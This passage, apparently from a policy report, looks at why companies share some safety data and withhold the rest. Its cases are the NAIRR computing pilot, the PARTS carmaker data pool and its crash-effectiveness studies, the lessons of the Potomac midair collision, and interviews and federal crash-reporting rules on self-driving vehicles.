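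Several projects concerned safety or trust. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, lists language model safety and security among the topics, along with privacy and generating artificial data to protect it. A team at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, set out to make models that interpret both images and text safe enough for uses such as self-driving vehicles. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes three projects on its experimental AI machines, including work on trustworthy AI for science.

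The announcements name the machines and the research questions but say little about data, and they don't mention records from an AI company or online platform. The teams probably used open datasets, which anyone could get from the pilot's website without applying, or data they had collected or generated themselves. Such data is enough to answer many safety questions. For example, a team can test whether a new training method makes a model refuse dangerous requests by using prompts it writes itself. But it can't learn from those prompts which dangerous requests real users make, or how often a commercial chatbot answers them.

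OpenAI's credits come closest to closing that gap, because up to $1 million of them is reserved on NSF's list for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Researchers can use them to query OpenAI's models and publish the failures they find. But they get the same kind of access as paying customers, which is less than the government testing institutes get.

### The programme in 2026

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. Government Executive (2026) reported in September that it was becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. By then the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF, and had more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) counts about 900 research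 teams and educators.

The operations centre will connect NAIRR to more scientific data, through systems that NSF funds in fields such as biomedicine, fusion energy and materials. In July 2026 NSF also announced a programme to make existing scientific datasets easier for AI systems to use. Neither announcement includes a request for records from platforms or AI developers. NSF has not publicly returned to the question it postponed, although the partners have largely stayed and the trust that officials hoped for in 2024 may have grown.

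### Why computing is easier to give than data

A company that gives away computing credits knows in advance how much they will cost. It also benefits because researchers learn to use its products and may later pay for them. Outsiders learn nothing about the company's failures from the gift, and the company can stop when the credits run out.

Sharing a dataset may cost a company more than donating computing credits, even if the dataset is far cheaper to supply, because sharing data carries risks. Suppose $1 million of computing credits costs a company $300,000 to provide. Preparing a dataset of user complaints costs only $100,000, but there is a 5% chance that a leak, a lawsuit or an embarrassing finding will cost the company $20 million. The expected cost of the dataset is then $1.1 million, nearly four times that of the credits. If the government paid for the preparation, the expected cost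 would fall only to $1 million. Removing names might halve the risk and bring the total, including preparation, down to $600,000, which is still twice the cost of the credits.

Privacy tools like those OpenMined contributed to NAIRR would not remove the risk that researchers find something embarrassing to the organization sharing the data. That risk is probably smaller for the Regenstrief Institute, which may be why it could offer clinical data as sensitive as anything a platform holds. Researchers who study patients' records mostly learn about illness and treatment, whereas those who study a platform's moderation records learn how well it protects its users.

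Donated computing is also easier for a government to replace than donated data. If NVIDIA had stayed out of the pilot, NSF could have bought computing from another supplier, if it had the money. But only the companies themselves can provide records of what users asked ChatGPT or what Facebook's moderators missed. The companies were most generous with computing, which public money could replace. Researchers who needed the companies' own records had to wait for a law or find a way to work without them.

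## Carmakers' pooled data on driver assistance

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is a joint research programme that carmakers formed in 2018 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. Nine competing carmakers gave the programme the build records of about 98 million vehicles. Analysts match these to police crash reports to find out how well driver assistance works.

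### A regulator with one vote

Carmakers send their records to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. MITRE is the independent third party that all sides trust to hold the pooled data securely and release only agreed results. It also convenes the members and analyses the data, with technical advice from the University of Michigan.

According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the Department of Transportation pays the partnership's whole cost. Carmakers pay no fee but contribute data and staff time. Each member has one vote on the governing board, which acts only when everyone agrees. NHTSA can order a carmaker to recall a dangerous car, but within the partnership it has one vote, just like Mazda or Mitsubishi. Any member may leave at any time.

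Requiring unanimous approval makes joining fairly safe, because a majority can't vote to use a member's data against it. It also lets any member block research that might embarrass it. With eleven carmakers and NHTSA voting, a proposal that each had an independent 95% chance of accepting would pass only 54% of the time. Outsiders can see which studies the board approved but not which it rejected.

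The partnership also protects its members by not naming them in its results. The rules in PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) require each class of vehicle to include models from at least three carmakers. The minivans, for example, came from Honda, Stellantis and Toyota. If only Honda and Toyota had supplied minivans, Honda could have subtracted its own figures from the total and learned Toyota's. With three carmakers, Honda can work out only the combined figure for its two competitors.

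Anyone can read the published reports, but MITRE also gives member carmakers pooled results to compare their own vehicles against. A carmaker that stayed out would miss that comparison, which reduces the incentive to free ride.

### The airline programme behind it

PARTS is modelled on an aviation programme. Since 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation industry and MITRE have used the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) to look for common hazards before they cause accidents. NHTSA calls it a successful model and says that through it regulators and companies learned to work together "within an atmosphere of trust". In 2017 a group of carmakers began exploring with NHTSA and MITRE how to adapt ASIAS for cars.

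Aviation also shows that safety records can accumulate for years without anyone acting on them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had counted 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

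The total works out at about 390 a month, but other records gave very different figures. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, compared several:

| Source | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by pilots, controllers and others | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | About 1.5 |
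| Collision-avoidance systems on airplanes | Urgent instructions to the crew to avoid another aircraft | 15 |
| FAA risk-assessment system | Aircraft within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| FAA performance-data system | Aircraft within 1,000 feet of each other | 65.6 |
| FAA performance-data system | Aircraft within 500 feet of each other | 5.6 |

The instruments recorded about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet, while people filed a little over 18 reports of close calls. People therefore reported at most a little over a quarter of the encounters. But reports add information that position data lack. These reports described confusing airspace, poor communication with controllers and helicopters flying too high, all of which contributed to the accident.

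ASIAS supplied the first estimates of close encounters, but later estimates conflicted with them. The NTSB therefore set up a group under Jana Price to find out what data existed and who had used them. The group found that the records showed a risk of collision, but that the organisations involved had only limited knowledge of the data. Before the accident, nobody had used some of the systems to track close encounters, which had no standard definition. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* quotes Nick Fuller, a senior FAA official, telling investigators that the airlines, the Army and the FAA had all failed to identify the risk.

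NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists "the absence of effective data sharing and analysis" among the contributing factors. In its finding of probable cause, the board blames the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to review routes and available data regularly, and failing to act on recommendations.

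More sharing alone might not have prevented the collision, because the FAA already had much of the position data. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), it also did not act on warnings from local controllers and helicopter operators. Gizmodo reports that reviewers had looked at near-collisions case by case. That approach can miss an unsafe route, because each flight on it may comply with the rules. Fuller said that most of the operations the FAA examined had been compliant.

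The FAA has since shown that such data can be useful. It began examining helicopter flights at airports across the country, and officials said that close encounters at Las Vegas fell by 30% in the three weeks after they made changes. The NTSB wants the FAA to define a close encounter and publish a database of them. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators in February 2026 that the FAA was starting to evaluate its data but had not developed a simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*.

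PARTS could run into the same problem. NHTSA's description of the partnership includes no requirement that carmakers change their cars, or that the agency write a rule, in response to the pooled data.

### Growth in members and data

PARTS began with six carmakers. MITRE's *Partnership to Improve Safety on America’s Roads Expands* announced in January 2021 that Subaru and Mazda had joined them. The partnership published its first study of how well the features work in 2022 and a much larger one in January 2025:

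| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 47 million | 98 million |
| Police-reported crashes | 12 million | 21.2 million |
| Vehicle models | 93 | 168 |
| States supplying crash data | 13 | 16 |
| Model years | 2015–2020 | 2015–2023 |

By December 2026, NHTSA listed 13 carmakers that had contributed data at some point, including Tesla and Volkswagen. They account for about 90% of new US vehicle sales. Few voluntary programmes cover so much of an industry, and the missing companies are too small to affect the overall results much.

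However, contributions have grown more slowly than membership. Eleven carmakers belonged to PARTS when it published the 2025 study, but only nine supplied data. Nissan had contributed to the 2022 study but not to this one, and Kia had only recently joined. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), published that August, used data from the same nine carmakers on the same 98 million vehicles, none of them built after July 2023. Its most recent crashes were from September 2023. NHTSA says contributions vary by study and over time, and its membership list does not specify what Tesla has supplied.

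General Motors supplied 44 of the 168 models in the study, or 26%, more than any other carmaker. This is only a rough measure of concentration. Some models sell far better than others, so the company's share of the vehicles may be higher or lower. Either way, the pool could probably do without any one member, as it did without Nissan.

### Matching cars to crashes

PARTS needs both carmakers' build records and police crash reports, because the build records contain no crashes and the police reports identify a car but don't reliably list its safety features. For each vehicle, the carmaker supplies the vehicle identification number, the driver assistance features fitted at the factory, the dates of manufacture and sale, and whether the buyer was a private customer or a fleet. NHTSA supplies police reports from 15 states, and Michigan's state police supply their state's reports through the University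 of Michigan.

MITRE then makes the records comparable. Many states record the point of impact on a car as an hour on a clock face, with 12 o'clock at the front, but others use phrases such as "right rear bumper". MITRE converts both into front or rear. It also works with each carmaker to translate the company's equipment records into standard definitions of the features. Finally, it looks for identification numbers that appear in both sets of records.

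Most of the data drop out along the way:

| Stage | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| In carmakers' build records | 98 million |
| In police crash reports | 36.8 million |
| In both | 7.7 million |
| In both, and in a type of crash relevant to the study | 2.1 million |

Only about a fifth of the vehicles in the crash reports matched a build record. The rest would include older cars, cars from companies outside the study, and models that sold too few units to qualify. Of the matched vehicles, 5.6 million had been in crashes that the features do not address or the method could not handle, such as crashes while turning or reversing, or crashes involving more than two vehicles.

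The remaining 2.1 million are still an unusually large sample, but they do not perfectly represent the country. Half of the matched crashes happened in Florida or Texas. PARTS left out California, Illinois and three other states because their records covered too few years or lacked essential details.

### Comparing cars with and without a feature

Cars with automatic braking may spend more or less time on the road than cars without it, so comparing their raw crash counts would be misleading. PARTS adjusts for this with a method called quasi-induced exposure. It estimates how much each group drives, and in what traffic, by counting a type of crash that the feature should not affect.

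For automatic braking, that comparison crash is being hit from behind. Cars that drive more in heavy traffic will be hit from behind more often, whether or not they can brake by themselves. Automatic braking should, however, make a car less likely to run into the one in front. If *S* is the number of cars that struck the vehicle ahead and *H* is the number hit from behind, the estimated effect is:

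reduction = 1 − (*S* ÷ *H* for cars with the feature) ÷ (*S* ÷ *H* for cars without it)

A smaller study that PARTS published in June 2025, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), gives counts that show how this works:

| | Struck the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 6,104 | 25,925 | 0.235 |
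| Without automatic braking | 5,213 | 10,502 | 0.496 |

Dividing 0.235 by 0.496 gives 0.47, a reduction of about 53%. Cars with automatic braking were involved in more crashes of both kinds only because more of them were on the road. PARTS then adjusted for model year, state, crash year and whether the car belonged to a fleet, which lowered the estimate to 48%. In its main studies, PARTS also adjusts for the driver's age and sex, alcohol or drugs, distraction, weather, light and speed limit.

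By the 2020 model year, so many cars had automatic braking that few cars without it were left for comparison. New cars crash less for other reasons too, so PARTS lowers its estimates for those years to avoid overstating the feature's effect. The comparison is also difficult because careful people may be more likely to pay for safety features. A careful driver hits other cars less often but can still be hit by a careless one, so some of the benefit of that driver's caution would be counted as an effect of the brakes. Adjusting for age, alcohol and distraction corrects only part of this error.

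### What the studies found

The January 2025 study estimated that automatic braking cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%. In November, PARTS used the same data to examine injuries. The estimates in PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) vary greatly by feature:

| Feature | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction in all crashes | Reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries |
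|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning alone | One vehicle leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning plus lane keeping, which briefly steers the car back | One vehicle leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
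| Warning, lane keeping and continuous lane centring | One vehicle leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Automatic braking reduced crashes that killed or seriously injured someone by a smaller amount, 41.8% (95% confidence interval 36.2% to 46.9%). The reduction for crashes with moderate or worse injuries is larger because nearly 90% of them caused only suspected minor injuries, and automatic braking reduced these minor-injury crashes by 57%. The worst crashes may often happen at speeds where the brakes can soften the impact but not prevent it.

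Automatic braking has improved, with the estimated reduction in crashes rising from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. Its effectiveness falls by about 4% for each extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight, and American cars are getting heavier. The pedestrian system is much less effective, and the estimates for crashes with the most serious injuries are too uncertain to show whether it helps more or less in them.

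In August 2026 PARTS looked for conditions in which the features might perform poorly. Cars with automatic braking made up an unexpectedly large share of crashes into the vehicle ahead when the driver was older, the road was curved or the surface was wintry. Cars with pedestrian braking were overrepresented in collisions with people aged 15 to 19. Cars with lane assistance were overrepresented when drivers aged 65 or over left the road.

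PARTS cautions that it did not directly test how well the systems worked and found associations, not causes. A carmaker could still use these results to decide what to test next. Pooling the data mattered here because even nine carmakers together had just 7,447 relevant collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

### Whether the feature was on

The most important fact missing from the PARTS data is whether a feature was switched on when the car crashed. Build records show that a car left the factory with lane keeping, but its owner may have turned it off. PARTS therefore measures the effect of having a feature in the car, which could be much smaller than the effect of using it.

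Suppose lane keeping prevents 20% of the crashes it is meant to prevent while it is on, but drivers leave it off for three quarters of their driving. If crash risk is otherwise the same, the study would find a reduction of 5%. It would find the same reduction if drivers always left lane keeping on but it prevented only 5% of those crashes. Carmakers therefore cannot tell from the estimate of 5.3% for lane warning with lane keeping whether they should make lane keeping less annoying, so that drivers leave it on, or improve the technology.

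This is a practical problem because, as the mileage study notes, drivers often turn lane keeping off and poor conditions can make it unavailable. In January 2025, MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) said future studies would try to establish whether a feature was on. That November, the injury study described this information as "unavailable", and the August 2026 study could not determine it either.

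The pool also lacks near misses because it contains only crashes reported to the police. It has no record of emergency stops that prevented a collision, or of cars braking hard for no reason on an empty road. Airline safety analysts can study close encounters, although nobody did so properly in Washington.

The published averages hide differences between carmakers. If five companies' brakes cut crashes by 60% and four companies' by 35%, with equal numbers of cars from each, the average would be 49%. A buyer who read that figure would not know that some cars were much safer than others. Each carmaker can find out privately whether it is below average, but faces no public pressure to improve.

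### What the mileage study added

Many cars can now send data to their manufacturer while on the road, through telematics. The June 2025 study tested whether carmakers would share some of this data. They supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023, a far larger set than PARTS found in earlier research.

All nine carmakers took part, but PARTS asked them for little data. It says each company supplied data on two models, a small sport utility vehicle and a pickup truck. Its list of models shows no pickup from Mazda, Mitsubishi or Subaru, so those three probably supplied fewer. Four companies supplied only readings that dealers had taken during service visits, three supplied only telematics data, and two supplied both. Most provided only a sample of their readings.

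Carmakers used different data formats and took readings at different intervals, and the readings became less frequent as cars aged. Of the 632,497 crashed vehicles from the models and states studied, only 279,993 (44%) had usable mileage data. These were disproportionately newer cars, which report more often.

Mileage readings let PARTS check its usual method, which infers how much people drove from how often other cars hit them. With the readings, PARTS could calculate crashes per mile directly. Before any adjustment, cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 91 times per billion miles, compared with about 220 times for cars without it. After adjustment, the reduction in these crashes was 50%, close to the 48% from the usual method.

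PARTS could also test the assumption behind that method, that automatic braking does not change how often a car is hit from behind. It found that automatic braking reduced these crashes by 6%, although a more cautious calculation could not rule out no effect. A reduction may seem surprising, since a car that stops suddenly gives the driver behind less time to react. If the 6% is right, the usual method slightly understates the benefit of automatic braking, and a reported reduction of 48% would really be about 51%.

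The mileage data were too limited to show whether lane assistance reduces crashes. The estimated reduction was 13%, but the confidence interval ran from a 25% increase to a 40% reduction.

The study's most useful lesson for other voluntary programmes may be that it needed little detail. When PARTS estimated a car's mileage from readings up to two years apart, its estimate was usually off by less than 500 miles, under 5% of a typical year's driving. One mileage total per car per year would therefore be enough for many purposes. Carmakers would not have to reveal where or when anyone drove, which would remove much of the privacy risk and most of the data-handling work.

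### Why carmakers took part

PARTS offered carmakers good terms, but the terms alone do not explain what they gave. MITRE, the voting rules, the anonymity and the absence of a fee were the same for every kind of data, yet contributions shrank sharply as the data became more revealing:

| Data in the published studies | Carmakers | Models | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features fitted at the factory | 9 | 168 | 98 million |
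| Mileage from any source | 9 | 18 at most | 8.6 million |
| Mileage that the car itself sent | 5 | 10 at most | About 3.3 million |
| Whether a feature was on at the time of the crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Carmakers reveal little by sharing a list of factory features, since a competitor could learn most of it from brochures. The crash data, which could embarrass them, comes from the police, so no carmaker has to volunteer a record of its own product failing. This makes PARTS very different from a programme that asks an AI developer for its misuse logs, or from the self-driving crash reports that NHTSA makes compulsory.

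Sensitivity probably does not fully explain the pattern in the table. The mileage study was a trial, and PARTS began with a few models to make quick progress. Some older cars may not record whether a feature was on, or may be unable to send that information. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is unable to supply data or prefers not to.

The findings have also been good for the members. Carmakers can tell buyers that a joint study with the government found that automatic braking halves rear-end crashes. Jennifer Morrison, head of vehicle safety at Mazda's North American business and chair of communications for PARTS, welcomed the 2025 results and pointed out that the industry had "voluntarily developed and deployed" the technology. A carmaker that expects good results has less reason to fear the analysis, and anonymity protects it if its cars are worse than average.

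But PARTS has also published unflattering results. It reported that lane departure warnings alone had no measurable benefit and that pedestrian braking prevented fewer than one in ten of the relevant collisions. Its August 2026 study was designed to find weaknesses. The consensus rule did not prevent this work, perhaps because the results were mildly embarrassing for the whole industry rather than for any one company. A proposal to rank carmakers by the quality of their brakes would be a much harder test of the rule.

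Public money removed another obstacle, the cost of taking part. In the earlier example, each of the five firms bore the whole cost of its contribution. In PARTS, the government pays for the secure storage, matching and analysis, so carmakers pay only to prepare records they already keep and to lend a few experts. This makes PARTS cheap to join, but it depends on one funder, and NHTSA warns that the funding model may change.

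The partnership's effect on the road is harder to establish. NHTSA's account lists nine reports but no car that a company redesigned or rule that the agency wrote because of them. Carmakers may have made improvements privately after comparing their vehicles with the average. The rise in automatic braking's effectiveness is weak evidence that they did, because carmakers built most of the cars in the study before PARTS published its first results in 2022.

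PARTS has proposed measuring the miles driven with each feature available and in use. Carmakers could supply this as a yearly total for each car, much as they supplied mileage. The totals would not show whether lane keeping was on in a particular crash, but they would help to distinguish a feature that works badly from one that drivers refuse to use. They would also give each company's competitors their first look at how often its customers switch features off, though only as part of an average.

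## Why self-driving car companies withhold crash data

A self-driving car records crashes in far more detail than the data carmakers have given PARTS. Cameras film the scene, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) track nearby objects, and a computer logs the software's decisions. Companies study these records to make their cars safer but rarely share them with outsiders, even though competitors' cars will eventually meet the same hazards.

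### What a full record contains

The sensor recordings show what was on the road. The software's log shows how it classified those objects, where it predicted they would go and how it responded. Staff later add labels, such as "cyclist hidden by parked van", so that colleagues can find the event among many hours of ordinary driving. Precise timestamps link these records, which matters because a delay of half a second can cause a crash.

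Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h, which needs about 9 metres to stop under hard braking, hits a cyclist. The lidar detected the cyclist from 33 metres away, but the software mistook the cyclist for part of a hedge until the car was 7 metres away. An engineer with the full record can see that the sensors and brakes worked and that recognition failed. A form might record only that a car of this model injured a cyclist in March. That description would also fit a crash caused by a dirty sensor or worn brakes, or one that no driver could have avoided, and each of those calls for a different repair or none at all.

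Engineers also use full records to train and test new software. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which programs trained on too few unusual road situations scored only 12.8% on a standard measure of how many objects they found. Records of near crashes are useful for the same purpose and also show what prevented the collision.

Little of this data reaches the public. Even the most comprehensive public datasets on self-driving crashes lack the exact time and location, the speed at impact and the car's movements beforehand. The "black boxes" that European law requires in highly automated cars do not record the location, path or time of an event in detail either. Academic researchers therefore make do with simulated crashes, police reports and dashcam footage from cars with human drivers.

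### Twelve interviews

To find out why companies withhold crash data, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023. Six worked for conventional carmakers or their suppliers, and six for specialists in automated driving. Most were engineers, researchers or technical managers, and their experience ranged from about 5 to more than 15 years. Three also had academic ties, including one who was a professor. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts because companies guard their intellectual property, which made open recruitment difficult.

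Each interview took place by video and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers had set topics but could follow up on whatever came up. They asked participants how they handled safety data, what they thought about sharing it and how they would prefer to work. Two researchers then tagged passages in the transcripts, grouped the tags into themes and traced how data moved through a company, from collection to reuse.

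Every participant saw benefits in sharing. One called it "crazy" that so many self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area kept recording the same streets. Participants thought companies could overcome the obstacles that earlier research had emphasised. Most already blurred the faces of passers-by, and their companies had ways to reduce the amount of data they stored and moved. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be an excuse for not sharing.

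### What the data give away

Participants worried more about what a competitor could learn from the data. A company's collection of crashes and near crashes shows which events it considers dangerous, and the industry has no standard for deciding which events count. For example, one engineer's team used a person lying on the ground as a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. A competitor who saw that label could copy the idea without repeating the work behind it.

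The format and labels can also reveal how a company builds its software. One participant said that competitors could infer sensor designs from the data, and another said that many recordings came from unannounced prototypes. Crash records show where the system fails. A participant described going through every image that a model got wrong, working out why, adding similar images to the training set and testing again. Anyone who obtained those images would learn the model's weaknesses and have a good idea of what the company was working on next.

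The last concern was that a shared recording could become legal evidence about who was to blame, because many dangerous events involve a driver who is looking at a phone or breaking the law. Drivers who feared this might refuse to let the company collect any data from their cars.

These datasets are also expensive to make. Raw recordings aren't labelled to show near crashes, and one manager said there was no easy way to search for the twenty situations in which a vehicle struggled most. Companies build search tools, hire contractors and sometimes buy start-ups to find and label such events. One participant's company had brought labelling in-house and employed 600 to 700 people to do it, all in the United States. At an assumed annual cost of $60,000 each, 650 people would cost $39 million a year.

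Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that data sharing is political even within a company. The quotations they publish support this conclusion less well than they support the other findings, since most are about competitors. Still, a team that has spent its budget on finding and labelling rare events might plausibly hesitate to give that data to another team for free.

### Safety knowledge as a competitive asset

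The study's second main finding is that participants considered what their companies had learned about safety to be private property, even though they agreed that safe roads are a public good. One said that the first company to develop the solutions would be the first to reach the market. Another said that "everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage" and hopes to own the one dataset with all the secrets.

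They can't all be right, and participants acknowledged that no company led in everything. But a company cannot find out what its data are worth to others without revealing the data, and engineers often find something new in old recordings, so withholding everything is the cautious choice.

None of the participants reported using outside crash data to design their cars. They used public datasets mainly to train staff, compare algorithms and gain visibility. A company that doesn't expect to use its competitors' crash data has little reason to offer its own in exchange.

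Sandhaus and colleagues contrast this secrecy with Volvo's decision to let other carmakers use its patented seat belt. That example offers limited encouragement for sharing crash data, because Volvo gave up licence fees but no secrets. Its patent had already disclosed how the belt worked. A self-driving company that released its crash records would give competitors knowledge they could not otherwise get.

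Better data-sharing software would not by itself get companies to share crash data. Suppose a company releases footage of 500 near crashes, with every face blurred and the files encrypted in transit. If 200 of the near crashes happened as its cars left tunnels, competitors would still learn that its cameras struggle with sudden glare.

One participant's company was working on federated learning, in which each company trains a copy of a shared model on its own records. It sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator, which combines them, so the records never leave the company. But the companies must first agree to improve a model that their competitors will also use, and those that see safety as a competitive advantage have a reason to refuse.

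Twelve interviews are too few to measure how common a motive is, but they can reveal widespread ones. If one in five people in the industry had a particular concern, a random sample of twelve would miss it only about 7% of the time. This sample was not random, however. People who agree to discuss secretive work are probably more open than their colleagues, so the industry as a whole is probably more reluctant to share data than the study suggests. All the participants also gave what the researchers call a Western viewpoint.

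None of the twelve interviewees is listed as a lawyer or senior executive, who would normally have to approve a data release. Engineers may find privacy manageable because they know how to blur faces, while a company's lawyers may still worry about a lawsuit. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what data workers think they would lose by sharing, but weaker evidence of why a particular company refused to share data.

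### A voluntary register of road tests

The US government tried a voluntary approach first. In 2020 NHTSA launched AV TEST (Automated Vehicle Transparency and Engagement for Safe Testing), an online tool that showed the public where companies were testing self-driving cars. James Owens, then the agency's deputy administrator, argued in NHTSA's *AV TEST Initiative Tracking Tool Launch* that a volunteer partnership had made information public quickly. He also cited the agency's five-star safety ratings as proof that non-regulatory tools work. But NHTSA bases those ratings on its own crash tests, whereas AV TEST relied on what companies chose to submit.

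Nine companies and nine states participated fully in the pilot of NHTSA's AV TEST program. After the agency opened the program to everyone in January 2021, participation rose to 52 companies, governments and associations, according to NHTSA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Announces Expansion of AV TEST Initiative*. VentureBeat's *U.S. NHTSA opens AV TEST autonomous vehicle tracking program to all stakeholders* (2021) counted 26 companies among them and listed Tesla, Baidu, Pony.ai and Amazon among those that had declined to provide data. Cathy Chase, who led a road safety group, cited reports that at least 80 companies were testing self-driving vehicles, which would mean that at most about a third of them had joined.

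The tool listed test locations, routes, dates, and the types and numbers of vehicles, with links to safety reports that some companies had published. Companies could choose which of these items to submit (Fortuna, 2020). VentureBeat's description of the tool mentions no crash records, so residents could apparently see how many cars a company was testing nearby but not whether any had crashed.

### The federal crash-reporting order

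In 2021 NHTSA issued an order that made some crash reports compulsory. It did not need a new law because it already had the power to order any person to file reports. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which controls both steering and speed while a human watches the road. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which the agency prepared in 2026 to renew the order, puts the number of companies named in the order at 106, about four times as many as had joined AV TEST.

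NHTSA has received thousands of reports since 2021. Using its experience so far, it expects this many each year:

| Type of report | Expected per year |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance crashes, due within five days | 3,704 |
| Self-driving crashes, due within five days | 2,810 |
| Less serious self-driving crashes, due the following month | 2,615 |
| Updates to earlier reports | 445 |
| Total | 9,574 |

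These are forecasts, and NHTSA considers the first a high estimate. The agency also expects each report to take a company about two hours and cost roughly $250 in labour. The whole system would cost the industry about $2.4 million a year. This is a small fraction of the assumed wage bill for one company's labelling staff, because the reports contain so little of what that staff produces.

NHTSA has amended the order three times, and the latest amendment took effect in June 2025. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, found that some duties became much lighter but the order's basic structure survived, despite speculation that the new administration would repeal it. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explained that the old deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends,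 although the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also no longer have to report a driver assistance crash solely because a car was towed away. In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster" while still advancing safety.

### What the order leaves out

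NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover near misses. When some commenters asked for broader reporting, the agency replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that reporting near misses would add to companies' burden and that reports of minor damage were less likely to be useful. A company can also leave out a crash in which another vehicle hit its self-driving car, if nobody was hurt, no airbag opened, nobody towed the car and the damage was probably $1,000 or less.

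Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without these, a reader may know that a car hit a cyclist but not how, or whether the company has since replaced the software. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

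A company has to report only the crashes it learns about. Self-driving fleets usually send detailed data to their operators, but most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some of those cars transmit very little. Consumer Reports points to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later from federal investigators. Its cars sent the company data on how the system was performing, but Ford had not designed those transmissions to report crashes.

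Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to find and report crashes. NHTSA kept its existing rule and replied that a company must act on information from any source, including news reports and lawsuits. Crashes can still go unreported under that rule, because a company whose cars send no crash data may not hear about them from any other source.

The rule makes comparisons between companies unreliable. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data systems may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Companies also don't have to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. An invented example with two carmakers shows how far this can mislead:

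| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 50 million | 20 million |
| Crashes serious enough to report | 100 | 80 |
| Share the carmaker learns about | 95% | 25% |
| Reports filed | 95 | 20 |
| Reports per million miles | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Carmaker B's system crashes twice as often as Carmaker A's, but B files about a fifth as many reports. Even after adjusting for mileage, B wrongly appears nearly twice as safe. The order also gives B little reason to improve its monitoring, because detecting more crashes would raise its published total.

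Crash report counts are also hard to compare over time. Companies had to report every self-driving crash, however minor, until the rules narrowed in June 2025, so a fall in reports since then may only reflect the rule change. Companies have also sometimes reported driver assistance crashes as self-driving ones, or the reverse, and one crash can produce several reports.

NHTSA designed the order as an early warning of defects, and it works better for that than for research. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation that began in May 2026, after the agency had identified 16 crashes in Texas. Some of Avride's cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles or failed to slow for stopped ones. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. NHTSA also uses complaints and news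 reports, so the order may not be the only reason it found the problem. But a pattern across 16 crashes was enough for the agency to open an investigation. It could then demand the detailed records from Avride, which competitors cannot do, even though their cars might make the same mistake.

### What companies publish themselves

Some companies publish more than the order requires. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports how many miles its cars have driven without a human driver and compares its crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers. The mileage fills one of the largest gaps in the order's reporting requirements, and outsiders can compare the crash counts with NHTSA's files. But Waymo chooses which human drivers to compare itself with, and a company with worse results would have less reason to publish them.

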